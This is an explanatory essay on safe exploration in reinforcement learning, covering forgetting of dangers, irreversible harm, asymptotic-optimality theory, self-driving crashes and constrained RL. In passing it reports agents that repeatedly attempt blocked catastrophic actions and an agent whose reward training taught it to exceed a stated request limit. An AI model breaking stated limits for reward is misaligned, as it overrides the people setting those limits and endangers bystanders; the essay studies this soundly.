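Their agent used A3C, a policy-gradient method. A separate program blocked its catastrophic actions, so they could count its attempts without letting any succeed. They then made the policy deterministic, so that the agent always took its most probable action, and set the learning rate to zero, so that the network's weights no longer changed. The table gives the attempted catastrophes per episode.

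| Policy | While learning continued | After learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Deterministic | 0.079 | 0 |

While learning continued, the deterministic policy made more than six times as many attempts as the random policy, or about one in every 13 episodes, which suggests that randomness was not the main cause. Stopping the learning reduced the attempts under both policies, to zero under the deterministic policy and to about one in 330 episodes under the random one. Randomness therefore does seem to account for a small part of the attempts.

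Saunders and colleagues also looked directly at the probability the policy gave the catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered the game, this probability kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent still played Pong well during these swings, so they would not have shown up in its score.

The swings may also explain why the deterministic policy did worse. When a random policy begins to drift, it sometimes takes the bad action while that action's probability is still fairly low, and the penalty pushes the probability back down. A deterministic policy gets no such penalty until the bad action has become its first choice, and then it takes that action every time.

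The experiment shows that continued learning causes the repeated attempts, but not exactly how, because setting the learning rate to zero stops churn and every other side effect of training as well as the slow loss of knowledge about dangers that the agent no longer meets. For safety, the mechanism hardly matters, since the agent keeps trying the dangerous action as long as it keeps learning.

If an agent didn't forget, its total number of catastrophes would eventually level off. With forgetting, the total keeps growing. At a steady rate of 0.012 attempted catastrophes per episode, an agent makes about 120 more attempts every 10,000 episodes. A developer can stop this by freezing the network, which is fine for a finished product in a world that stays the same, but doesn't help during training or for an agent that has to keep adapting.

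### Recent work on deep RL

These experiments are eight or nine years old and used small networks and algorithms that researchers have since improved. Agents trained with the newer algorithms still forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a driving simulator on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking spaces.

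The experiment compared three algorithms. PPO is a widely used policy-gradient method that discards its data after use. SAC stores its data in a replay buffer, which here had room for a million records. Drama learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside that model. PPO and Drama lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces as soon as training moved on to diagonal ones. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million and then began to lose it too. By then, records of perpendicular parking had shrunk to a quarter of the buffer but had not disappeared.

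When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, all three algorithms did about as well on each task as when they trained on it alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity to learn all four skills, and they forgot because of the order of the data. One of the algorithms, Drama, learns a model of the world, but that model is itself a neural network and can forget like any other. An agent with a learned world model may therefore still forget what is dangerous.

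The usual remedy for forgetting in an algorithm without a replay buffer is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It helped PPO only a little. Without EWC, performance on each earlier task, measured from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.90 between the end of training on that task and the end of the experiment. With the best EWC settings, it fell by 0.76. Stronger penalties made new tasks harder to learn.

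Nolle and colleagues measured successful parking, not crashes, and they changed the tasks, whereas the agent in Adventure Seeker changed its own data by succeeding. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) addresses danger more directly. In one of its simulations, a robot arm works through a series of household tasks near a coffee mug, and tipping the mug incurs a cost. The task changes every two million steps and the series runs twice, but the rule about the mug stays the same.

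One of their agents used CPO, an algorithm that trains under a limit on average cost. Its violations jumped when the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, which might only mean that the new movements were unfamiliar. But they jumped again when the button task returned, after the agent had already learned to do it while tipping the mug less often. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the agent had forgotten its safety constraint.

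They also tested Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a reward that falls whenever the agent incurs a cost. It avoided the jump in violations but completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO. A robot arm that does very little is unlikely to knock over a mug, so it is hard to tell how much Safe EWC avoided violations by remembering the danger. In a simpler test, where a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it lost and regained legs, Safe EWC had lower costs than CPO, less forgetting and slightly higher reward.

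Storing old experience also had drawbacks. Coursey and colleagues tried a version of PPO that replays past data. It ran out of memory on their two larger problems and earned the lowest reward of all the methods on the smallest one.

Forgetting doesn't always show up as worse performance. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, most of the algorithms did almost as well as before when an earlier task returned, and some did better. These algorithms had not yet reached their best performance, so what they learned on one task still helped with the others. CPO, which had learned faster, forgot more.

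Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, propose a definition that separates forgetting from performance. They let a learner train on data that it generates from its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new, so a learner that forgets nothing should, on average, make the same predictions afterwards. The *propensity to forget* is the amount by which it doesn't:

Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ qₖ*)

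Here q is the learner's predictions at time t, qₖ* is its average predictions after k updates on its own data, and D measures the difference between them. A learner that follows the rules of probability exactly (an exact Bayesian learner) has a Γ of zero, so learning doesn't require forgetting. But every neural network tested had a Γ above zero, even when its training data came from an unchanging source.

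Sanati and colleagues found that a DQN agent learning Cart-Pole became more prone to forgetting while it was taking in new information and less prone as its knowledge stabilized. In simpler prediction tasks, they found that networks learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting, because some of what a network learns early on is wrong and has to be discarded. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a developer wants the agent to forget its early mistakes about the task but keep its early lessons about danger, and the training algorithm treats both as old information.

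### Large pretrained models

The agents described so far started with random weights and learned one narrow task at a time. Most of today's prominent agents start as large models already trained on huge amounts of text or robot data, and these seem to forget much less.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared two ways of teaching such a model a new skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in RL it produces its own answers and learns from a reward for correct ones. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. They then tested abilities the models had before this training. These stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved with RL, but got worse as it improved with supervised fine-tuning.

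The model forgot more when training had changed its behaviour on the new task more, as measured by the KL divergence between its old and new output probabilities. RL changes a model's behaviour less because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives with some probability. This suggests why the small agents behave so differently. A network that starts from scratch has to change almost everything to learn a task, while a pretrained model is often already close to a good solution. The finding also implies that RL would cause more forgetting if the new task required a large change in behaviour.

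Studies of robots suggest the same. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large pretrained robot models by RL on one task after another and saw little or no forgetting, without any special technique for preventing it. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar resistance in robot models that learn by imitation, given strong pretraining and a small store of old examples. However, these studies concern skills, which an agent practises more often than it practises avoiding a rare accident.

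*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) looked at safety itself. The experiments used 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools and a second language model scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave something out. In one, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug without naming the dose. Before safety training, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, guessed 1,500 mg and updated the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

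Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters first on safety and then on helpfulness, and compared them with copies that had only one kind of training. The measure of persistence was

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

This measure equals 1 if the later helpfulness training did no damage to safety and 0 if it erased the gains from the earlier safety training. The average was 0.84, meaning that 84 percent of the safety gains survived, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second instead, the models kept only about 4 to 11 percent of their helpfulness gains.

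The training method limits what we can conclude from this study about trial and error. Plaut used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), again with LoRA. In DPO the model learns from a fixed collection of paired attempts at the same task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempt in each pair more probable and the other less so. Different language models had produced these attempts in advance, so the model being trained never learned from the consequences of its own actions. The delivery robot's trouble began when its own success changed its data, which couldn't happen here. The study does test a later part of the process, because the helpfulness training no longer rewarded safe behaviour as such, and the models mostly stayed safe anyway.

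Plaut suggests that this happened because safe and helpful behaviour overlap. Asking for the missing dose is safe and reasonably helpful, so helpfulness training would do little to discourage it. The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to change much, which Plaut considers unlikely but doesn't rule out. The four models were far from the best available, and all the tasks came from a single benchmark. A more direct test would train a language-model agent by RL until it stopped taking some dangerous action, keep training it on other work, and count how often it took that action again.

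Other studies have found that later training does weaken safety. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that RL training for web search weakened language models' earlier safety training, even though their ordinary refusal rates looked unchanged. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that models can lose their safety guardrails during later fine-tuning, and tests a way of training the guardrails to survive it better.

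An agent can also learn to break a rule it hasn't forgotten. In Shen's experiments, the instructions stated the request limit every time, so the model could hardly have forgotten it, but training on task reward still taught it to exceed the limit. A danger buffer or a few replayed examples can restore a lesson that has become rare in the training data. But if breaking the rule earns more reward, the agent will keep learning to break it unless the examples come with a penalty that outweighs the gain.

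## Harm that cannot be undone, and how much is acceptable

An agent that forgets a danger will meet it again, and how much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Harm is *reversible* if some later action can restore what was lost, and *irreversible* if no action can. A delivery robot that drives into a flower bed can back out, and if it falls on its side, a passer-by can stand it up. If it knocks down a pedestrian who then dies, no one can undo the death.

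RL researchers often call an outcome irreversible if the agent can't undo it by itself. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) defines an irreversible state as one in a part of the environment that isn't connected to the states with high reward. Its example is a robot arm that has pushed an object out of reach, which a person can fix by putting the object back. By this definition, a fallen robot and a dead pedestrian are both irreversible, although only the death is permanent. The argument's third premise is about permanent harm. Both kinds of harm can also happen on computers. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't make a stranger forget a confidential email they were sent.

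### Why most theory leaves permanent harm out

Many proofs that an RL algorithm will learn well assume an *ergodic* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe such an environment as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. A robot helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash, and most physical systems would break before they had explored much. People take this into account when they learn. A novice pilot at first flies a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the motor stops, and a skier avoids a valley with no lift out of it.

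In an ergodic environment it makes sense to try everything, as R-max does, because the worst that a mistake can cost is time.

Resets have the same effect as ergodicity, because however badly an episode ends, the next one begins from a starting state. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes human interventions of this sort as forgiving the agent's mistakes, since they return the system to a chosen state by means the agent doesn't have. In a mathematical model or an Atari emulator, the reset restores everything. Carrying the delivery robot back to the depot resets the robot but doesn't heal a pedestrian it has injured. A model in which every episode starts afresh doesn't represent that injury after the episode ends.

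Some researchers do treat resets as something to minimize. *On Reward Structures* proposes counting each one as a loss of 1 and judging an algorithm partly by how few it needs. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to bring the robot back to a safe state, and calls for a human only when that policy has failed N times. This saves labour, but the test cannot prevent an irreversible outcome, because N failures are evidence that the robot is already stuck. The test also concerns only the robot's own situation.

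Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why theorists need some assumption of this kind. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. One way around this is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. But Plaut and colleagues point out that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Under this standard, even an agent that has chosen Hell counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

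### How small risks add up

If an agent has a probability p of causing irreparable harm each day, the probability that it does so at least once in n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, this comes to about 97 percent over ten years.

| Daily risk | Over one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 3.6% | 31% |
| 0.001% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

These figures are for one robot. A fleet of a hundred, each with a daily risk of 0.1 percent, would have an irreparable accident about every ten days.

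This works even if the days aren't independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each step's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of all the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The paper contrasts this with the usual goal in learning theory, which is for the *average* loss per step to shrink towards zero. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 mistakes in its first 100 million steps and 100,000 in its first 10 billion. Its error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, which is good progress if a mistake means a lost point in Pong. But if each mistake is a death, the total matters more than the rate, and the total has grown tenfold.

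The calculation above assumes a constant risk, but ideally an agent gets safer as it learns. If the daily risk starts at 0.1 percent and halves every year, the chance of an irreparable accident over ten years falls from 97 to about 52 percent, and hardly rises after that. Most of the danger then comes in the first years, when the agent knows least. If forgetting instead keeps the risk at a low but steady level, as in the Pong experiment, the eventual result is the same as in the table.

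Suppose the designers of the delivery robot accept a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident over ten years. The daily risk must then be no more than about 1 in 360,000. To be 95 percent confident of this from experience alone, they would need about 1.1 million robot-days without a death. That would take a thousand robots three years, and the designers would have to run most of the risk before they knew how large it was.

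### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that explore without the protection of ergodicity. They prove, roughly, that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any world has to keep trying everything, and that sooner or later something it tries will destroy it, unless it has lost the ability to do that thing.

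Their agent never gets a reset. At each step t it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its history, h, is everything that happened before step t. An *environment* ν (nu) is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. The theorem covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This class is far larger than MDPs and includes worlds that change over time and worlds with traps. V(π, ν, h) is the expected discounted future reward of policy π in environment ν after history h, scaled to between 0 and 1, and V*(ν, h) is the highest value any policy could achieve there.

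An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V*(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) → 0 as t → ∞

An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Such an agent may keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent at the bottom of a pit is optimal if it can do no better there. They are therefore weaker than requiring the agent to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning.

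The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. This means the agent cannot earn nearly the maximum reward for the rest of time. It may still receive the maximum now and then, even infinitely often.

Under that assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal, any given event E will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. E is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring forever and there is a fixed plan of k steps that would cause E with probability at least some ε > 0 whenever the agent followed it from that situation. For a weakly optimal agent, the slightly weaker result is that either E happens or such situations stop taking up a steady share of the agent's time.

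#### Why the proof works

Suppose the delivery robot is a strongly optimal agent. It often passes the top of a certain flight of stairs, has driven down them three times, and will never do so again. Suppose also that a second world is identical to the real one until the robot's fourth trip down the stairs, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could compute this world as easily as the real one, so the robot's guarantee has to hold there too.

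Because the robot never makes the fourth trip, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. In the second world, the best action at the top of the stairs is to drive down, which has a value of 1. The robot instead drives past and collects its ordinary rewards, which No Heaven keeps below 1. The gap between what it gets and what it could get therefore never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. So the robot must go down a fourth time. The same reasoning applies to every later trip, so the robot must go down infinitely often.

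If each trip has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n trips is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. This is the same calculation as for the daily risk, applied to an agent that isn't allowed to stop.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and if it survived, it would have to jump again.

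#### What the theorem does and doesn't cover

The theorem works for any event, so E could be "the robot kills a pedestrian", in which case the second possibility, incapacitation, is desirable. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost much of their ordinary ability. They grant that the word wouldn't suit a chess program. It also wouldn't suit a robot arm behind a barrier, which can't reach people but can still do its job. A developer can satisfy the theorem without any harm occurring by removing the agent's access to the catastrophe.

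No practical system is guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, and common ways of exploring fall far short of that. For example, an ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades over time can miss a fact about its world that appears only at very long intervals. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a DQN will destroy itself. We hardly need the theorem for an ε-greedy agent that never stops exploring, because its random moves will eventually produce every possible sequence of actions, though this can take a very long time. Cohen and colleagues' result sets no time limit either, so an agent could satisfy it and still remain intact for longer than the universe has existed.

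An agent can also escape this danger by giving up the guarantee. AIXI is a theoretical agent that starts with beliefs about every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward according to those beliefs. It may eventually stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that can always take a safe action worth 0.5. Its other action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of one half that the date never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward has risen to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action for good and never finds out whether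 it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

Cohen and colleagues think their result shows that the safe exploration problem is fundamental and won't fade as AI improves. This seems right about agents that can't rule anything out, but an agent that has read about gravity doesn't have to take seriously a world in which the fourth fall leads to paradise. Their proposal, an agent that lets a mentor explore for it, also relies on outside knowledge. For real systems, the theorem is mainly a reason not to demand an agent that is certain to find the best policy whatever the world is like, because such an agent will sooner or later take every risk open to it.

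### Forbidding harm or weighing it

Some harm may be acceptable even if it is permanent. Most societies let teenagers learn to drive, even though people die in road accidents every day.

Saunders and colleagues call an agent safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action, even at the start of training. They deliberately let the human overseer decide which actions count as catastrophic. This is practical, but it makes the standard only as good as the overseer's judgement.

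A literal ban on ever causing harm is too strict for any machine that moves among people. Moldovan and Abbeel note that in most environments there is always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system, so they ask for a level of safety that the user chooses rather than certainty. Similarly, no developer can reduce a car's probability of hitting a pedestrian to zero without keeping the car off the road. A workable standard therefore has to limit the probability of harm, and whoever sets the limit must decide how much risk is worth taking and for what purpose.

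The case for weighing harm now against benefit later is most persuasive when delay also kills people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, examined this trade-off for automated cars in *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises two of their scenarios for the United States, where more than 37,000 people died on the roads in 2016.

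| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | nearly perfect |
| Time until they account for 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the scenario where self-driving cars are introduced early, they improve with use and are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them and in the short run in most.

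These are projections that depend on assumed rates of adoption and improvement. RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the study. The main reason for caution about applying the study to RL is that even its early cars are better than the average human driver when they go on sale. Total deaths therefore start to fall almost at once, and nobody has to accept more deaths at first in return for fewer later. An agent that starts training from scratch is much worse than a human driver. The study supports releasing a competent system that will keep improving, but it doesn't support training a beginner in traffic. RAND adds that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had become safer than a human driver, so even a developer who agreed with the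 study couldn't easily show that its cars were safe enough to release.

Better estimates also wouldn't remove the difficulty that some people gain while others lose. If automated cars cut 37,000 deaths a year by 10 percent, 3,700 fewer people die, but some of the remaining 33,300 would have survived with human drivers. Somebody who only counts lives will see no problem in this, but somebody who thinks people have a right not to be put in danger for the sake of others will want to know whether those in danger agreed to it. Irreversibility sharpens the disagreement, because a developer can pay for a broken fence and leave its owner no worse off, but can't do the same for a person who has died.

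The two views partly agree, because even the one that permits weighing harm against benefits justifies harm only if the developer couldn't get the same benefit more safely, for instance on a closed track or with a second person in the car.

### Who bears the risk

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, use two fatal crashes to show what safe exploration means outside the laboratory. One involved an Uber test car, and the other a Tesla that its owner was driving with Autopilot on. They argue that both products were in effect being tested in public, and that companies that collect driving data this way put pedestrians and other drivers at risk.

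Neither car was exploring by RL, which would have meant trying unfamiliar actions to see what they led to. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes. Its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a car that followed a premapped route under prediction and braking rules that engineers had designed. Tesla's Autopilot was a set of driver-assistance features in a car on general sale. The companies were arguably exploring, since they put imperfect systems on public roads and used the data to improve them. The crashes are therefore not evidence of how RL agents behave, but they bear on what a company owes the people around its experiment.

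#### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit a woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been travelling at about 45 miles per hour and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into its path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

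Uber relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency. The operator had been looking at a mobile phone for about a third of the trip. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, and traced them to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Raji and Dobbe incorrectly write that the NTSB declared the safety culture to be the official cause, but their broader point still holds, since the NTSB's report is mostly about the company.

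The operator had driven the same route 73 times without an accident. A record like this feels reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a fatal crash were 1 in 1,000 per trip, which would be far too high, there would still be a 93 percent chance of completing 73 trips without one. The NTSB calls the loss of attention that comes from this reassurance *automation complacency*, and found that Uber had neither properly recognised the risk nor done enough to control it.

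Uber could have reduced the danger considerably without giving up its tests. It had removed the second operator from its cars and switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. After the crash it restored both safeguards and began to monitor its operators' attention in real time. When it resumed testing in Pennsylvania that December, its cars drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. The death is therefore hard to defend even for someone willing to trade present harm for future benefit, because very little of the benefit depended on testing without these precautions.

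#### Williston, 2016

In the Tesla crash of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. Raji and Dobbe attribute the crash to the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and to Tesla's weak method of checking that drivers were paying attention. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), supports them on both points, but its statement of probable cause begins with the truck driver's failure to give way, which they leave out. A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, and the NTSB again blamed a truck driver who failed to give way and a car driver who relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla for not restricting Autopilot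 to the conditions it was designed for.

#### Consent

The people involved in these crashes differed in how far they had accepted the risk. The driver at Williston had chosen to use Autopilot, although he may not have understood its limits, and he used it in ways the manufacturer had warned against. Uber's operator had taken a job that involved supervising an experimental car. The woman killed in Tempe had not agreed to take part in the test and gained nothing from it.

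Millar and Hepner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, argue that developers should borrow from medical ethics. At a minimum, they want stronger informed consent, so that unsuspecting people learn they are subjects of a technological experiment. In a drug trial, patients hear about the risks beforehand and can refuse. This seems much harder on a street. A sign on a delivery robot could tell people that it is still learning, but someone who needs that pavement to get home can't really decline. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, raise similar concerns about systems that experiment automatically on whole populations, in areas like transport and health, where most people couldn't opt out even if they knew.

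A public authority can give or refuse permission on everyone's behalf, which is a weaker protection than individual consent but a feasible one. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with an operator in the car, and Uber submitted none. California reviewed applications before it issued permits. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary scheme after the crash, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving it. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before any test began. When the NTSB adopted its report, twenty months after the woman's death, Arizona had not changed its requirements.

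## Setting a limit on harm during training

If a developer can't reduce the risk of harm to zero, somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. *Constrained RL* makes that decision part of the learning problem. Its usual form is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), an ordinary MDP with a cost function C, which gives each step a cost just as R gives it a reward, and a limit d. The agent has to find the policy π that solves

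maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*. A problem can also have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, as Shen did with the request limit, but it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward by running in a wide circle and incurred a cost outside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer who knows how much harm is acceptable can set d directly, but cannot calculate the matching penalty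 before training.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* finds the penalty weight, λ, during training. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a while and estimate its cost J_C.
2. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with 0 if that is negative.

The weight therefore rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it. The number α sets how fast the weight changes.

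Suppose the delivery robot can drive through a playground or around it. Through the playground, it delivers 46 parcels a day and passes dangerously close to somebody 75 times. Around the outside, it delivers 20 parcels and has 20 close passes. Each parcel earns a reward of 1, each close pass costs 1, and the limit is 25 close passes a day. The playground is the better route until λ exceeds 26/55, or about 0.47. To be generous, let the robot know both routes from the start and switch as soon as the other becomes better. With λ starting at 0 and α = 0.001, this happens:

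| Days | Weight λ | Route | Close passes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | rises from 0 to 0.45 | playground | 75 |
| 11–16 | falls from 0.50 to 0.475 | outside | 20 |

If training stops after day 16, the finished robot is well within its limit. But it broke the limit on ten of the sixteen days and averaged 54 close passes a day over the whole period.

The delay comes from the update rule. The weight starts at 0 and equals α times the accumulated excess over the limit, so it reaches 0.5 only after this robot has made 500 excess close passes. Making α ten times larger gets the robot out of the playground after one day, but the weight then swings up and down, and the robot soon settles into a cycle of ten days outside the playground and one day in it. It then averages exactly 25 close passes a day, even though it makes three times the permitted number every eleventh day.

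Starting with a high weight also has drawbacks. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial weight of 1,000 in their simplest environments, which kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. They add that the weight may be too low again by the time the agent learns something new. In their circle task, a four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and went far over the limit. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark for these algorithms, note that the version of the method they tested is not theoretically guaranteed to meet the limit.

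### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training, not only the last one. Each update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy πₖ and collect a batch of experience.
2. Use the batch to predict how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
3. Among policies close to πₖ, choose the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d.
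4. Check the proposed change against the batch, and shrink it if it breaks either condition.
5. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore reward and take the step that reduces cost fastest.

"Close" means that the average KL divergence between the old and new policies is at most δ. The new policy must stay close because the batch contains only data from the old policy, so predictions about a very different one would be unreliable. CPO also calculates the right penalty weight from scratch at every update, so it doesn't have to build the weight up from past violations.

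Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update of the kind in step 3, before the shortcuts needed to compute it in practice, the cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which are common settings, the second term is about 1,400ε. Costs in this formula are discounted, so if each step costs at most 1, the total can never exceed 100. With a limit of 25, the bound therefore guarantees nothing once ε is above about 0.05.

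In practice, CPO did much better than the bound requires. It kept approximately to the limit in all the original experiments, which used a simple moving point, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, and it generally earned at least as much reward as the Lagrangian method. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by penalizing the agent for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, much as intrinsic fear does, and this removed nearly all the remaining harm above the limit.

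### Tests in Safety Gym

CPO did less well in the Safety Gym environments. In each one, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding some mixture of dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The robot is a point, a small car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

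Ray and colleagues call the average cost per step over all of training the *cost rate*. If an episode has T steps, the average episode during training meets the limit d when the cost rate is at most d/T. Their limit of 25 over 1,000 steps therefore corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

The table gives averages over 18 environments, with three training runs in each. A value of 1 matches the result of ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. TRPO is a related algorithm that limits the size of each update.

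| | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the final excess over the limit but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but failed to meet the limit in nearly every environment, which contradicts the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and conclude that the new environments are harder. They also left out CPO's extra safety margin, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since CPO had been close to the limit even without it. None of the constrained methods learned to move Doggo both well and safely, and the Lagrangian ones earned about 5 percent of PPO's reward or less with that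 robot.

In its announcement, OpenAI described the goal of such work as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them. The algorithms it tested can't do this. Ray and colleagues write that model-free methods without replay buffers must *continually* experience unsafe events to learn about them. In Coursey and colleagues' experiments, a cost limit didn't stop CPO from forgetting.

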